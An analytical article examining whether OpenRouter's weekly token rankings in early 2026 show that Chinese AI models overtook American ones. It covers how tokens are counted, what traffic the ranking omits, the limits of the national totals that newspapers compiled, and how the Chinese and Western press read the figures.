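# What OpenRouter token rankings reveal about global AI model adoption in early 2026

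## OpenRouter and how its ranking counts tokens

OpenRouter is an American company that gives software developers a single connection to hundreds of AI models. It also ranks those models by the amount of text they process. In the week of 9 to 15 February 2026, the top-ranked Chinese models together processed more text than the top-ranked American ones for the first time, and many newspapers reported a change in global AI use. Whether the ranking supports that conclusion depends on what OpenRouter counts and whose use it includes.

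OpenRouter's ranking counts tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Before a model can work on a text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list of whole words and parts of words. Most companies charge by the token, usually with a higher price for the text the model produces (output tokens) than for the text the customer sends (input tokens).

Developers mostly reach models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. A coding tool, for example, uses an API to send a file to a model for correction, whereas a person typing into ChatGPT uses a finished app. Some companies, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) private and only rent out access. Others publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model within the terms of its licence. DeepSeek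 and Alibaba's Qwen are Chinese families of these open-weight models.

### From request to bill

Alex Atallah, a co-founder of the digital marketplace OpenSea, and Louis Vichy founded OpenRouter in 2023, according to Real Python. A developer opens an account, buys credit and receives a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The developer's program then sends a prompt and the name of a model. OpenRouter chooses a company to run that model, forwards the prompt and returns the answer. If that company's machines are down, OpenRouter tries another. The company that ran the model reports how many tokens the request used, and OpenRouter uses that number to calculate the price, which it deducts from the credit.

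OpenRouter makes its money from a fee on credit purchases and adds no markup to model prices. The fee is 5.5 per cent of the purchase, with a minimum of 80 cents, or 5 per cent for payment in cryptocurrency. OpenRouter's *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* (2025) gives the examples of $5.50 on a $100 purchase and 80 cents on a $10 purchase. Customers can also use their own key from a model company, which OpenRouter allows without charge up to an allowance. Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026), an outside estimate, puts OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $50 million in March 2026. If all of that came from the 5.5 per cent fee, customers were buying credit at a rate of roughly $900 million a year.

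The company that developed a model (its author) may differ from the company whose computers run it (the provider). In the spring of 2026, OpenRouter's home page, *The Unified Interface For LLMs*, showed requests for Claude Opus 4.6 going to Google, Anthropic or Amazon, although Anthropic alone developed the model. If a Chinese model has open weights, an American provider can download it, run it in an American data centre and sell the output to an American customer, and the ranking still lists the tokens under the Chinese author. OpenRouter also chose providers mainly by price until late 2026, when it replaced a system that it described as "mostly sending traffic to the cheapest provider" with one that also weighs speed and reliability.

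In the headlines of February and March, a "Chinese" token means one processed by a model from a Chinese developer. The ranking does not record where the text went or who earned money from it.

### How large the platform was

OpenRouter had more than 60 providers in early 2026. A common description of it in that period also gives over 400 models and about 5 million developers, but both of those figures need correcting.

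Around March 2026, OpenRouter's home page listed 300+ models, 60+ providers, 5M+ "global users" and 30 trillion tokens a month. Its About page repeated the first three figures, but further down the home page the user count was 4.2M+, so the 5 million figure should be treated with caution. "Users" also includes people who aren't developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), refers to "millions of developers and end-users", and OpenRouter runs a chat page for people who don't write software.

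OpenRouter's published model count fell and then rose again. The company advertised 400+ models around July 2025, when it had 1M+ developers. The figure in the December 2025 study was "more than 300+ active models", and the lower number was still on OpenRouter's home page the following spring. By 28 May 2026, OpenRouter (2026) was again advertising 400+ models, now with 8M+ developers. The count may have dropped because the lower figure included only "active" models and left out retired ones. During the weeks that made the headlines, the company itself was giving the figure as 300+.

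OpenRouter grew so fast that its token figures were out of date within months. Weekly volume rose from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens in the six months before that May announcement, and around September OpenRouter's *The Unified Interface For Every Model* gave a figure of more than 500 trillion tokens a month, about seventeen times the spring figure. In August OpenRouter (2026) announced its sale to the payments company Stripe and promised to keep its name, product and neutrality between models. Stripe completed the purchase on 10 November, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026).

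### The counting rule

OpenRouter ranks models by their total tokens over the last day, seven days or thirty days. Each model's total is the sum of input and output tokens from all its public requests, counted by day in Coordinated Universal Time. This description comes from a September 2026 version of OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, some months after the crossover. The rule was probably the same in February, since Aubakirova and colleagues used the same sum in December 2025.

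The ranking adds input and output tokens together with equal weight. In late 2025 the average request on OpenRouter had over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, so the ranking mostly measures how much text people and programs send to models. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and OpenRouter counts those tokens as output. One model can therefore use many times more output tokens than another to give the same one-line answer to the same question.

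OpenRouter also ranks each variant of a model separately. The most important variant is the free one, which customers can use at no charge. In the ranking of early September 2026, the free version of MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, held sixth place, and the free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American chipmaker Nvidia, held eighth. Separate entries help show how much of a model's traffic people paid for, but they also split its total, which can keep it out of the top ten. In a hypothetical week when tenth place requires 700 billion tokens, a model whose paid and free versions each have 600 billion would not appear in the top ten, although its combined 1.2 trillion would qualify.

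The cut-off matters because the chart shows ten models and groups the rest as "Others". Journalists who added up the listed models by country omitted the rest, which undercounts a country with many middling models more than one with a few very popular ones. A better calculation is now possible with the feed documented in OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, which lists the fifty largest entries for each day since 1 January 2025, plus one row for everything else. Anybody with an OpenRouter key can download it. The results may not match the February headlines exactly, since OpenRouter may restate its figures.

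A harder problem lies in the token itself. OpenRouter does not count tokens with one common tokenizer. It takes the number that each provider reports, and different model families cut the same text differently. Here is an invented example, with the sentence "The invoices were unreadable." and two imaginary tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Pieces | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | The / invoices / were / unreadable / . | 5 |
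| B | The / invoice / s / were / un / read / able / . | 8 |

Tokenizer A has whole entries for "invoices" and "unreadable"; B has to assemble both from parts. If customers sent this sentence a million times to a model with tokenizer A and a million times to a model with tokenizer B, the second would stand 60 per cent higher in the ranking, with exactly the same amount of work behind it. (Real tokenizers may differ by more or less than this.)

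OpenRouter warns in its documentation that a token in one provider's row is "not directly comparable" to a token in another's. In *Data API*, its guide to the downloadable figures, it also advises readers to treat the row for everything outside the top fifty, which adds up tokens from many providers, "as a coarse magnitude only". The press totals for "Chinese models" and "American models" also combined counts from several companies' tokenizers, so by OpenRouter's own standard they too are only coarse magnitudes.

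The documentation gives no conversion factors, so we cannot tell whether differences between tokenizers favoured the Chinese or the American side in February. Those differences alone could explain a lead of a few per cent. They are a much less plausible explanation for a two-to-one lead, because one side's tokenizers would have to split the same text into about twice as many tokens as the other's. They also cannot easily explain a sudden rise in one model's count from week to week, because a model normally keeps the tokenizer it was released with.

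OpenRouter also cautions that token volume does not measure requests, users or money, and that some models write at greater length than others. The company calls the ranking a measure of "adoption, not quality". But the ranking can overstate how widely a model is adopted, because one customer running a busy program can use more tokens than thousands of people who each ask one question a day.

### What the ranking leaves out

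According to its Data API guide, OpenRouter excludes private models, private endpoints and zero-data-retention traffic from all the data it publishes, including the ranking. Under zero data retention, which OpenRouter defines in *Zero Data Retention*, the provider does not store the customer's data for any length of time. Customers can require it for a whole account, a group of models or a single request.

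The customers who are not visible are therefore those with confidential data to protect. OpenRouter does not list them, but they probably include hospitals, banks, law firms, public bodies and companies that will not let a supplier keep their source code. OpenRouter's default settings also suggest this. When a customer asks for zero retention, the defaults let self-serve accounts use providers that keep some data for safety purposes, but do not let enterprise accounts use them.

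The ranking omits zero-retention traffic, but this does not necessarily make it understate American models. Aubakirova and colleagues associate closed, proprietary models with regulated and enterprise work, which gives some support to the assumption that cautious companies prefer American models. But a cautious company that wants a cheap Chinese open-weight model has good reason to run it at an American provider with zero retention, and the ranking omits that traffic too. OpenRouter stores token counts for each request, so it could presumably measure what it leaves out, but its documentation gives no figure.

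Far more use of AI never touches OpenRouter at all:

- Direct APIs. A company that buys Claude from Anthropic, or a DeepSeek model from DeepSeek, adds nothing to the ranking. Large buyers have a plain motive to do this, since they avoid the 5.5 per cent fee.
- Cloud platforms. Amazon and Google sell access to models to their own cloud customers. Those requests count only if they arrive through OpenRouter.
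- Chat apps. Conversations in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app or DeepSeek's app run on their makers' own systems, and this is how most members of the public meet a language model.
- Self-hosted models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines leaves no trace on the platform. Aubakirova and colleagues note that this applies most to small models, which people host themselves more often than large ones.

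OpenRouter's figures leave out some use of both American and Chinese models. They exclude self-hosted use, which is only possible with open-weight models, and Chinese developers publish many of those. They also exclude use through direct contracts and chat apps, which includes models from both countries, and they don't show how that use is split between the two countries.

### The *State of AI* study

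Most writers on OpenRouter have relied on a December 2025 study by Aubakirova and colleagues for details beyond the totals, such as where customers live or what they ask for. The study covers more than 100 trillion tokens. Two of its five authors, Malika Aubakirova and Anjney Midha, worked at a16z, and the other three, including co-founder Alex Atallah, worked at OpenRouter. Aubakirova designed the analysis and wrote the paper, while OpenRouter supplied the platform and the data.

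Both institutions stood to gain from a favourable picture, since a16z was already an investor in OpenRouter. That is a reason for caution about claims of how much of the world the counts describe, but not about the raw counts, which OpenRouter needs for billing. OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report* (2025), the announcement of the study, describes "a bird's-eye view of global LLM traffic", and the paper calls the platform a "representative lens" on the use of large language models. The paper's limitations section is more modest, acknowledging that a single platform offers "only a partial view" that leaves out enterprise use, locally hosted models and closed internal systems. This description is better supported, because the paper doesn't compare OpenRouter's customers with a sample of AI users elsewhere, which it would need to do to show that the platform is representative.

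The study used metadata that OpenRouter keeps for each request, including the time, the model, the provider, the number of tokens in and out, and whether the model called an outside tool. The data did not include the text of the prompts or answers. The study assigned usage to the country in the customer's billing details, which misplaces usage when a multinational company pays for all its offices from one account. It classified models by where they were developed and counted Taiwan and Hong Kong with China.

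The study's method is weakest in determining what people used the models for. OpenRouter ran a random sample of about 0.25 per cent of prompts and responses through a Google text classifier, which assigns topics such as programming or role-playing games, and the authors grouped those topics into broader categories. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which is perhaps 250 tokens in English, while the average prompt was 6,000 tokens long. A long automated request often opens with a block of standing instructions from the app. Consistent labels go back only to May 2025.

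It is also somewhat unclear whose prompts were in the sample. The study describes an opt-in scheme that gives customers a discount for sharing data, which would tilt the sample towards people who care about price. OpenRouter's later privacy documentation seems to describe something broader, since it allows the company to categorise prompts anonymously even from customers who have not opted in. The company may have changed its practice between the two texts. Either way, the study's figures for kinds of work rest on much weaker evidence than its token totals.

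The main data series runs from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, ending ten weeks before the crossover. Over that period, Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 per cent of weekly tokens. Their share rose from a low of 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025.

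## The weekly figures for February to early April 2026

The OpenRouter and a16z study ends at 30 November 2025, so the totals in the headlines come from other sources, mostly National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), a Chinese financial newspaper. OpenRouter's chart doesn't group models by country, so the newspaper sorted the listed models by their developers' nationality and added up the tokens for each group. Song Xinyue (宋欣悦) wrote many of the newspaper's weekly reports. Other outlets repeated the totals.

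The table shows these sums in trillions of tokens, along with the total for all models on OpenRouter where one was reported. Most of the figures marked "about" were calculated from a percentage change reported a week later. For example, a rise of 31.48 per cent to 12.96 trillion means that the previous week's figure was about 9.86 trillion.

| Week (2026) | Listed Chinese models | Listed US models | All models on OpenRouter |
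|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 February | 2.27 | above 2.27 | – |
| 9–15 February | 4.12 | 2.94 | – |
| 16–22 February | 5.16 | 2.70 | 12.1 or 13.95 |
| 23 February–1 March | about 3.11 | about 3.11 or more | – |
| 2–8 March | 4.19 | 3.63 | – |
| 9–15 March | 4.69 | 3.294 | about 16.9 |
| 16–22 March | 7.359 | 3.536 or 2.954 | 20.4 |
| 23–29 March | about 9.86 | about 3.01 | about 22.7 |
| 30 March–5 April | 12.96 | 3.03 | 27 |

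At the end of February, CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, repeated the newspaper's figures of 5.16 trillion and 2.7 trillion tokens. *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜* (宋, 2026) gives the totals for 9 to 15 March. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026), written for the business news service Yicai, gives the totals for the following week, and *The number of calls to large AI models in China increased* (2026) gives those for the week to 5 April.

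The American total for 2 to 8 February is missing from this record. It must have been higher than 2.27 trillion, because the press described the following week as the first in which the Chinese models led.

Two sources give different American totals for 16 to 22 March. Lv reports 3.536 trillion, while *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (2026), from the technology blog AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide, reports 2.954 trillion. Both give the same Chinese total and compare the American one with 3.294 trillion the week before, so Lv found a rise of 7.3 per cent and the blog a fall of 10.3 per cent. The gap of 0.58 trillion is roughly what one model near the bottom of the list had at the time. The lower total probably leaves out one of the four American models Lv named, which would explain why the blog found a fall.

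Nearly all the change in the table is in the Chinese total. The American total stays between 2.7 and 3.6 trillion from the crossover onwards, although OpenRouter's total traffic roughly doubled between February and early April. Use of American models might have stayed flat while use of all others grew, but the American total covers only the top of the list, so it could look flat for other reasons.

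### The models behind the rises

A handful of new models produced most of the Chinese growth.

| Model | Developer | Release | Weekly tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | 1.04 (9–15 March) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January 2026 | about 1.51 (9–15 February) |
| Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | early February 2026 | 1.34 (9–15 March, free version) |
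| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai | 11 February 2026 | 0.78 (16–22 February) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | 12 February 2026 | 2.45 (16–22 February) |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi | 18 March 2026 | first place (16–22 March) |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 2 April 2026 | 4.6 (30 March–5 April, free version) |

GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 both came out in the middle of the crossover week. The growth rates in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) allow rough estimates of each model's tokens that week. M2.5 reached 2.45 trillion tokens after a rise of 197 per cent, so it had about 0.82 trillion in its first few days. GLM-5 had about 0.3 trillion. Kimi K2.5, by then two weeks old, had about 1.5 trillion, more than the other two combined. Kimi K2.5 therefore contributed more to the crossover than the model named in most of the later headlines.

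M2.5 took over the following week, adding about 1.6 trillion tokens while the Chinese total rose by only 1.04 trillion. GLM-5 also grew, and Kimi K2.5 lost about 0.3 trillion, so the other Chinese entries must have together lost at least 0.75 trillion or left the list. Some of M2.5's traffic came through coding tools that offered the model for free.

In March the growth came from other models. M2.5 fell from about 1.86 trillion tokens in the first full week of the month to 1.75 trillion in the second, while the free version of Step 3.5 Flash rose 79 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 rose 25 per cent. MiMo-V2-Pro then ranked first in the week of its release, ahead of Step 3.5 Flash, M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. GLM-5 Turbo, a newer Zhipu model, was sixth.

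The last row depends most heavily on a single release. According to CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), a Global Times article republished by China's trade promotion council, Alibaba launched Qwen3.6 Plus on the Thursday, and by the Saturday it was using more than 1.4 trillion tokens a day, a record for the platform. Its 4.6 trillion for the week exceeds the entire rise of about 3.1 trillion in the Chinese total. The other Chinese entries come to 8.36 trillion, about 15 per cent less than the Chinese total a week earlier. Some of the new model's customers had presumably moved from those entries, so Chinese use would not necessarily have fallen without the launch. An earlier preview version used another 1.64 trillion, bringing the two Qwen entries to 48 per cent of the Chinese total, which began to fall the following week.

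### The week of 23 February to 1 March

Reports in March dated China's unbroken lead from 2 March, though Chinese models had already led for two weeks in February. National Business Daily's headlines largely explain why the count did not start earlier. On 2 March the newspaper reported that M2.5 was still first but had fallen 37 per cent, and that GLM-5 had dropped off the list. On 9 March it put the Chinese total at 4.19 trillion, up 34.9 per cent, and described China as ahead of the United States "again" (再次).

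Dividing 4.19 trillion by 1.349 gives a Chinese total of about 3.11 trillion tokens for the missing week, which ended on 1 March, down about 40 per cent from 5.16 trillion. A week later 宋 called 9 to 15 March the second week running with China in front, so the Chinese models cannot have led in the missing week, and the American total must have been at least about 3.11 trillion. These reports are not enough to establish its exact value.

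It is also unclear whether American models regained the lead that week or only appeared to on the list. In the ranking CGTN described from around 28 February, M2.5 had about 1.7 trillion tokens, DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.8 trillion, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 each had a little over 0.6 trillion. The first three add up to 3.1 trillion, almost exactly the Chinese total worked out above, although CGTN's seven days may not match the calendar week. GLM-5 seems to account for the difference, because it was still receiving about 0.6 trillion tokens a week, but none of them counted once it fell below the cut-off.

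With GLM-5 included, the Chinese total would have been about 3.7 trillion, which might have been enough to keep the lead. If the model that replaced GLM-5 on the list was American, the change also raised the American total.

### How the newspaper made the national totals

National Business Daily did state its limits. In each report 宋 gave the totals for "listed" models (上榜), meaning those named at the top of the weekly chart. The figures for 9 to 15 March show how few models that could be:

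- MiniMax M2.5: 1.75 trillion
- Step 3.5 Flash (free): 1.34 trillion
- DeepSeek V3.2: 1.04 trillion
- one further entry, lower down: 0.56 trillion

The Chinese total of 4.69 trillion tokens is the sum of these four entries. It excludes every other Chinese model on OpenRouter, including older versions still in use.

The sum also leaves out Hunter Alpha, a model that appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March without a named developer and came seventh that week with 0.666 trillion tokens. The newspaper could not assign it to a country, but Xiaomi later identified it as a test version of MiMo-V2-Pro. Counting Hunter Alpha as Chinese would bring the total for 9 to 15 March to 5.36 trillion. The rise to 7.359 trillion the following week would then be 37 per cent instead of the reported 57, so about a third of the reported growth rate came from counting the model as Chinese only in the second week.

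The accounts also covered different numbers of models, with Lv adding up the top nine and Gülen the top ten. These made up only a little over half of the traffic. By Lv's figures, the listed Chinese and American models had 10.9 of 20.4 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 March. By 5 April they had 16 of 27 trillion.

### 66, 61 or 37 per cent

The Chinese share of OpenRouter tokens in the third week of February was 66 or 37 per cent, depending on the total used. Chinese models accounted for 5.16 trillion of the 7.86 trillion tokens used by the listed Chinese and American models, or 66 per cent. National Business Daily also gave a figure of 13.95 trillion for mid-February, and 5.16 trillion is 37 per cent of that.

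The 13.95 trillion tokens are probably the total for the whole platform. The newspaper described them as the total for the ten most used models, but that cannot be right, because its own Chinese and American sums for the week come to 7.86 trillion. The other 6.09 trillion, more than all the listed Chinese models had together, would have to belong to top-ten models from neither country. A platform total is also more consistent with OpenRouter's traffic three weeks later, which was about 16.9 trillion.

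On 25 February, Gülen put the platform's weekly total at about 12.1 trillion tokens. Neither figure comes with exact dates, so the two may cover different weeks, or the same week with different cut-off days. With 12.1 trillion as the base, the Chinese share is 43 per cent. The listed Chinese models therefore had about two-fifths of OpenRouter's tokens in their best week of February.

The "61 per cent" in Gülen's headline is the Chinese models' share of the top ten models' tokens, 5.3 trillion out of 8.7 trillion. The article's opening paragraph wrongly calls it a share of "total token consumption". The article gives that total further down as 12.1 trillion, and those 5.3 trillion tokens are 44 per cent of it.

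(The 5.3 trillion is itself slightly odd. Gülen names four Chinese models in the top five, and the first three had 2.45, 1.21 and 0.78 trillion. DeepSeek V3.2, in fifth place, cannot have had more than the 0.78 trillion of the model in third, so the four can have had at most 5.22 trillion. National Business Daily's 5.16 trillion fits them exactly if DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.72 trillion. The larger sum may include another model or cover slightly different days.)

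The same side led among the most used models whichever percentage is used, but only 61 or 66 per cent would mean that most of OpenRouter's traffic went to Chinese models. The range of 37 to 44 per cent is a minimum, since it assumes that Chinese models outside the top ten had no traffic.

### What the cut-off did in July

The cut-off had its greatest effect in the summer. On 27 July, 宋 (2026) reported in *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* that the American total had fallen by 67.86 per cent in a week, to 2.34 trillion tokens. The Chinese total was 33 trillion, or 14.1 times as much, which is the figure in the headline.

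In the same article, 宋 reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, eighth and ninth the week before, had dropped off the list. The only American entry left was the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. 宋 added that it was the first time in almost a year that the list had no Anthropic model.

A model that leaves the list may still have many users. The American total had been about 7.28 trillion tokens the week before, all from Nemotron and the two Claude models. The model in ninth place now had 1.76 trillion, so each Claude model could have had up to that amount without being counted. Suppose they had 1.7 trillion each. The three American models would then have had 5.74 trillion between them, a fall of 21 per cent instead of 68, and the Chinese total would have been less than six times as large. The true figure for the three lies between this case, the most favourable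 for the American side, and the reported one. It would still leave out every other American model on the platform.

A week later the American total rose by 87 per cent, from 2.34 to 4.38 trillion tokens. 宋 (2026), in *前五全是中国产品！中国AI大模型调用量连续十四周领跑*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had joined the list in eighth place with 1.95 trillion tokens, after a price cut of 80 per cent. Luna's usage had risen 456 per cent, so it must have had about 0.35 trillion tokens the week before, when it was not on the list and so was not counted in the American total. Its addition explains nearly all of the American rise. The ratio of Chinese to American tokens fell from 14.1 to 6.4 that week, while OpenRouter's total traffic changed by only 2 per cent.

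Between those two reports, on 28 July, a headline on the Chinese news site Jiemian put Chinese models' share of the market at two-thirds (界面, *中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球，占据全球三分之二市场份额*, 2026). If most of the remaining third was American, Chinese models had a little over twice as many tokens as American ones, far less than fourteen times as many.

### Shares by model author

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) also has a chart of shares by model author, which adds up all of a company's models before cutting off the list. This chart is much better for comparing countries, although it still omits the smaller authors' names.

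No such breakdown is available for February alone, but Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which analyses the data behind that chart, covers the four weeks to 14 April. Six Chinese developers had 52 per cent of the tokens. Google had 13 per cent, Anthropic 12 and OpenAI 10, and adding xAI and Nvidia brings the American share to about 37 per cent. Developers outside the weekly top nine had the remaining 11 per cent. The Chinese developers would still be ahead even if all of that were American, so by early spring their lead extended to the whole platform.

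Chinese models' lead over American ones was much smaller than in the newspaper totals. In the totals by author, Chinese models had about 1.4 times as many tokens. Among listed models alone, they had 3.3 times as many in the week of 23 to 29 March and 4.3 times as many the week after. The American companies' traffic was spread over many models, most of them too small to make the list.

Codesota also found that the Chinese developers had 15 per cent a year earlier, when Google alone had 37 per cent. Over the year, Google's tokens grew fourfold, Anthropic's more than fivefold and the Chinese developers' about 39-fold.

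The same gap between the two measures appeared in June. *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026) reported that the listed American models had 4.25 of 46.7 trillion tokens (9 per cent) in the week of 22 to 28 June. The article also cited a report by the research firm Exponential View, in which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 33 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens that month. The weekly American total therefore left out at least 24 percentage points of American use.

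The use of unlisted models casts doubt on the crossover itself. In the week of 16 to 22 February, the listed Chinese models led the listed American models by 2.46 trillion tokens. If the platform's total was 13.95 trillion, about 6.09 trillion tokens went to models off the list. American models would have needed roughly 70 per cent of those tokens to draw level, assuming that Chinese models had the rest. A comparison of Codesota's shares with the newspaper totals for 23 March to 5 April suggests that American models had nearly 60 per cent of the unlisted tokens then and Chinese models about 15 per cent, with the rest unassigned. If the same split held in February, the two countries were about level that week, at 6.3 trillion tokens for the American models and 6.1 trillion for the Chinese.

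In the crossover week, Chinese models led by only 1.18 trillion tokens among the listed models. On the same split, American models would still have been ahead across the platform if its total was above about 9.8 trillion, which it probably was. This estimate is rough and may favour the American side, because Codesota's four weeks extend into the period when the Chinese total was falling. OpenRouter's daily figures for the top fifty models would allow a better estimate. For now, the February crossover is well supported for the models at the top of the list, but Chinese models may not have passed American ones on OpenRouter as a whole until several weeks later.

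## How Chinese and Western press read the figures

Journalists and analysts drew three main conclusions from the weekly totals. Some concluded that developers around the world now prefer Chinese models. Others thought OpenRouter was too small and unusual to show that. A third group saw a market splitting in two, with cheap Chinese models used for most of the text and expensive American ones for the hardest work. Each view had supporters in China and in the West, and several writers held more than one.

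### Developers are choosing Chinese models

Alongside its totals, National Business Daily argued that foreign developers were "voting with their feet", since most of OpenRouter's customers are outside China. It also stressed that several Chinese companies had risen at the same time. If both points hold, neither loyal domestic users nor a single successful release can explain the lead.

An English-language blog post, *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage*, made the same case, saying that "the global developer population voted" and that many of the voters were American. The comparison with voting has a weakness, because the ranking counts tokens rather than customers.

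Chinese state media made the argument early and continued to make it. In late February CGTN interpreted the ranking as evidence of growing adoption by "overseas developers". In September China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) pointed out that three of the five most used models were Chinese, so the lead did not depend on a single product. Hu Yanping, a professor at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told the newspaper that Chinese companies offered a wide choice of models, low prices, open weights and frequent releases.

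The Global Times added an argument about price. In *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, Chu (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the ranking an endorsement of the models' capability and stability as well as their cost. DeepSeek had raised its prices significantly in mid-August, yet its V4.1 Flash model led the ranking in October with 41 trillion tokens, 60 per cent more than the week before. Growth after a price rise would be good evidence that customers want more than low prices. But Chu mentions the increase only for DeepSeek's "latest flagship models", and it isn't clear that V4.1 Flash was one of them, since "Flash" is usually a name for a smaller, cheaper model.

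The most emphatic Western reading of the figures came from Minevich (2026), an American investor. In *The AI 'death zone' is here*, an opinion piece for Fortune, he called OpenRouter "the closest thing the AI industry has to a Nielsen rating" and wrote that American companies using Chinese AI "are choosing it, workload by workload".

The comparison with Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, wrongly implies that OpenRouter's users are a representative sample. Nielsen recruits households that together resemble the viewing public, while OpenRouter counts whoever opens an account. Minevich's figures also need correcting. He wrote that Chinese models took all five top places for the first time in July, but the Global Times had already reported Chinese models in the top six places in early April. He put the platform's traffic at more than 20 trillion tokens a week, which was roughly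 right for March, but it had reached 69 trillion by early August.

His best evidence was that Chinese models accounted for 58 per cent of the tokens American firms used on OpenRouter by mid-July. Fortune (2026) reported 57 per cent for one week that month, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cited Bloomberg's figure of roughly 60 per cent. These figures exclude Chinese customers, so demand within China does not explain the lead, but they cover only American firms that use OpenRouter.

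A case from March supports the same view without relying on the ranking. Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding software, released a model called Composer 2, and users noticed that it resembled Kimi K2.5. Both Lv and Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, reported that Cursor then acknowledged having built it on the Chinese model. Cursor could have started from any open-weight model, and its product depended on the choice. Its decision is therefore stronger evidence of preference than a developer trying a new release for a week, although it is only one company.

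### OpenRouter is too small and unusual

Doubts about OpenRouter's ranking were public before most of the crossover headlines appeared. On 18 February the hosts of TBPN, an American technology talk show, discussed the Chinese models then at the top of it. According to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), they estimated that OpenRouter handles only 1 to 2 per cent of the tokens that language models process worldwide. They also thought its traffic was skewed towards open models, because developers can buy proprietary models directly from the companies that make them. Consumer products bypass the platform too, including Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results), which may be the largest user of language models in the world.

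The summary's claim that the major laboratories do not offer their models through OpenRouter goes too far, because Google's and Anthropic's models were among the most used on the platform that month. The argument requires only that most of those companies' customers buy elsewhere. TBPN Digest gives no source for the 1 to 2 per cent figure.

OpenRouter's customers use it to compare models, change them easily or save money. All three motives probably make them more likely than other buyers to use a cheap new Chinese model. The sample's small size alone would not be a serious objection, since pollsters estimate a whole country's opinions from a thousand people, and 1 per cent of the world's tokens, drawn at random, would be an enormous sample.

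Some writers thought the platform was more informative because it was unusual. The American venture investor Tunguz accepted that OpenRouter "is not the whole AI economy" but saw it as close to where developers compare prices daily and switch quickly. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* estimated that all services of this type handle less than 10 per cent of the world's tokens, but argued that they are "where competitive pressure surfaces first" because their customers are not bound by contracts. A bank with a yearly OpenAI contract may want to leave in February but have to wait until December.

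If that is right, the ranking is an early indicator, and companies elsewhere should follow later. But because switching is easy, developers also try models that they do not keep using. Tunguz himself observed that token use surges after launches, as developers test new models on a large scale. One week's ranking cannot show whether developers have made a lasting switch or are only testing.

The Financial Times took a middle position in its 26 March article *The rise of China's hottest new commodity*, which Michael Parekh quotes at length in his technology newsletter. The article reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones "in token consumption", according to OpenRouter data. Further down, it noted that OpenRouter handles "only a fraction" of global use and that the industry relies on it because such data are scarce elsewhere.

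Lists of well-known customers need similar care, because an article can cite a company as evidence of a Chinese takeover even if the company does most of its work with American models. In July, *China's cheap AI flood*, by the China-focused European consultancy Sinolytics, named DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens as adopters of Chinese AI. But Airbnb had told the American broadcaster CNBC that it ran mainly on American models. It called its use of Chinese open-weight models "limited" and said all of it went through certified providers in the United States.

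Chinese-language writers and Chinese outlets also made the sceptical case. In August, 华侨网's *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026) called it somewhat hasty (略显草率) to conclude from the ranking that Chinese AI had surpassed American AI. The clearest warning came in November from Yicai Global, a Shanghai business news service, whose *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) listed the kinds of use that the ranking omits and concluded that its figures "cannot be directly equated with global market share". Lv's report, which the same service had published in March, began with Chinese models "dominating global usage of artificial intelligence" and carried no such warning.

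*Chinese Token Export* (Weijin, 2026), a sceptical article by a Chinese research group, notes that OpenRouter's data leaves out foreign companies' calls to a Chinese developer's own API. The data may therefore understate how much Chinese companies sell abroad, even if it overstates their market share.

### Cheap volume and expensive work

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, published on 18 July, presented the third view. Most corporate work doesn't need the best model, so companies can send routine coding, summaries and customer service to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for difficult problems. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, compared using a top model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". An unnamed investor expected open models to handle 95 per cent of companies' queries eventually, with the other 5 per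 cent possibly going to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Individual customers described the same division of labour. DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, told Fortune that the delivery company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi. In March 2026, *AI Dynamic Shifts as China's Token Surge Transfers 'Digital Electricity'*, a column on the Shanghai news site City News Service, mentioned a European software studio that used Kimi K2.5 for 80 per cent of its routine reasoning and kept models such as Claude for the hardest fifth of its work.

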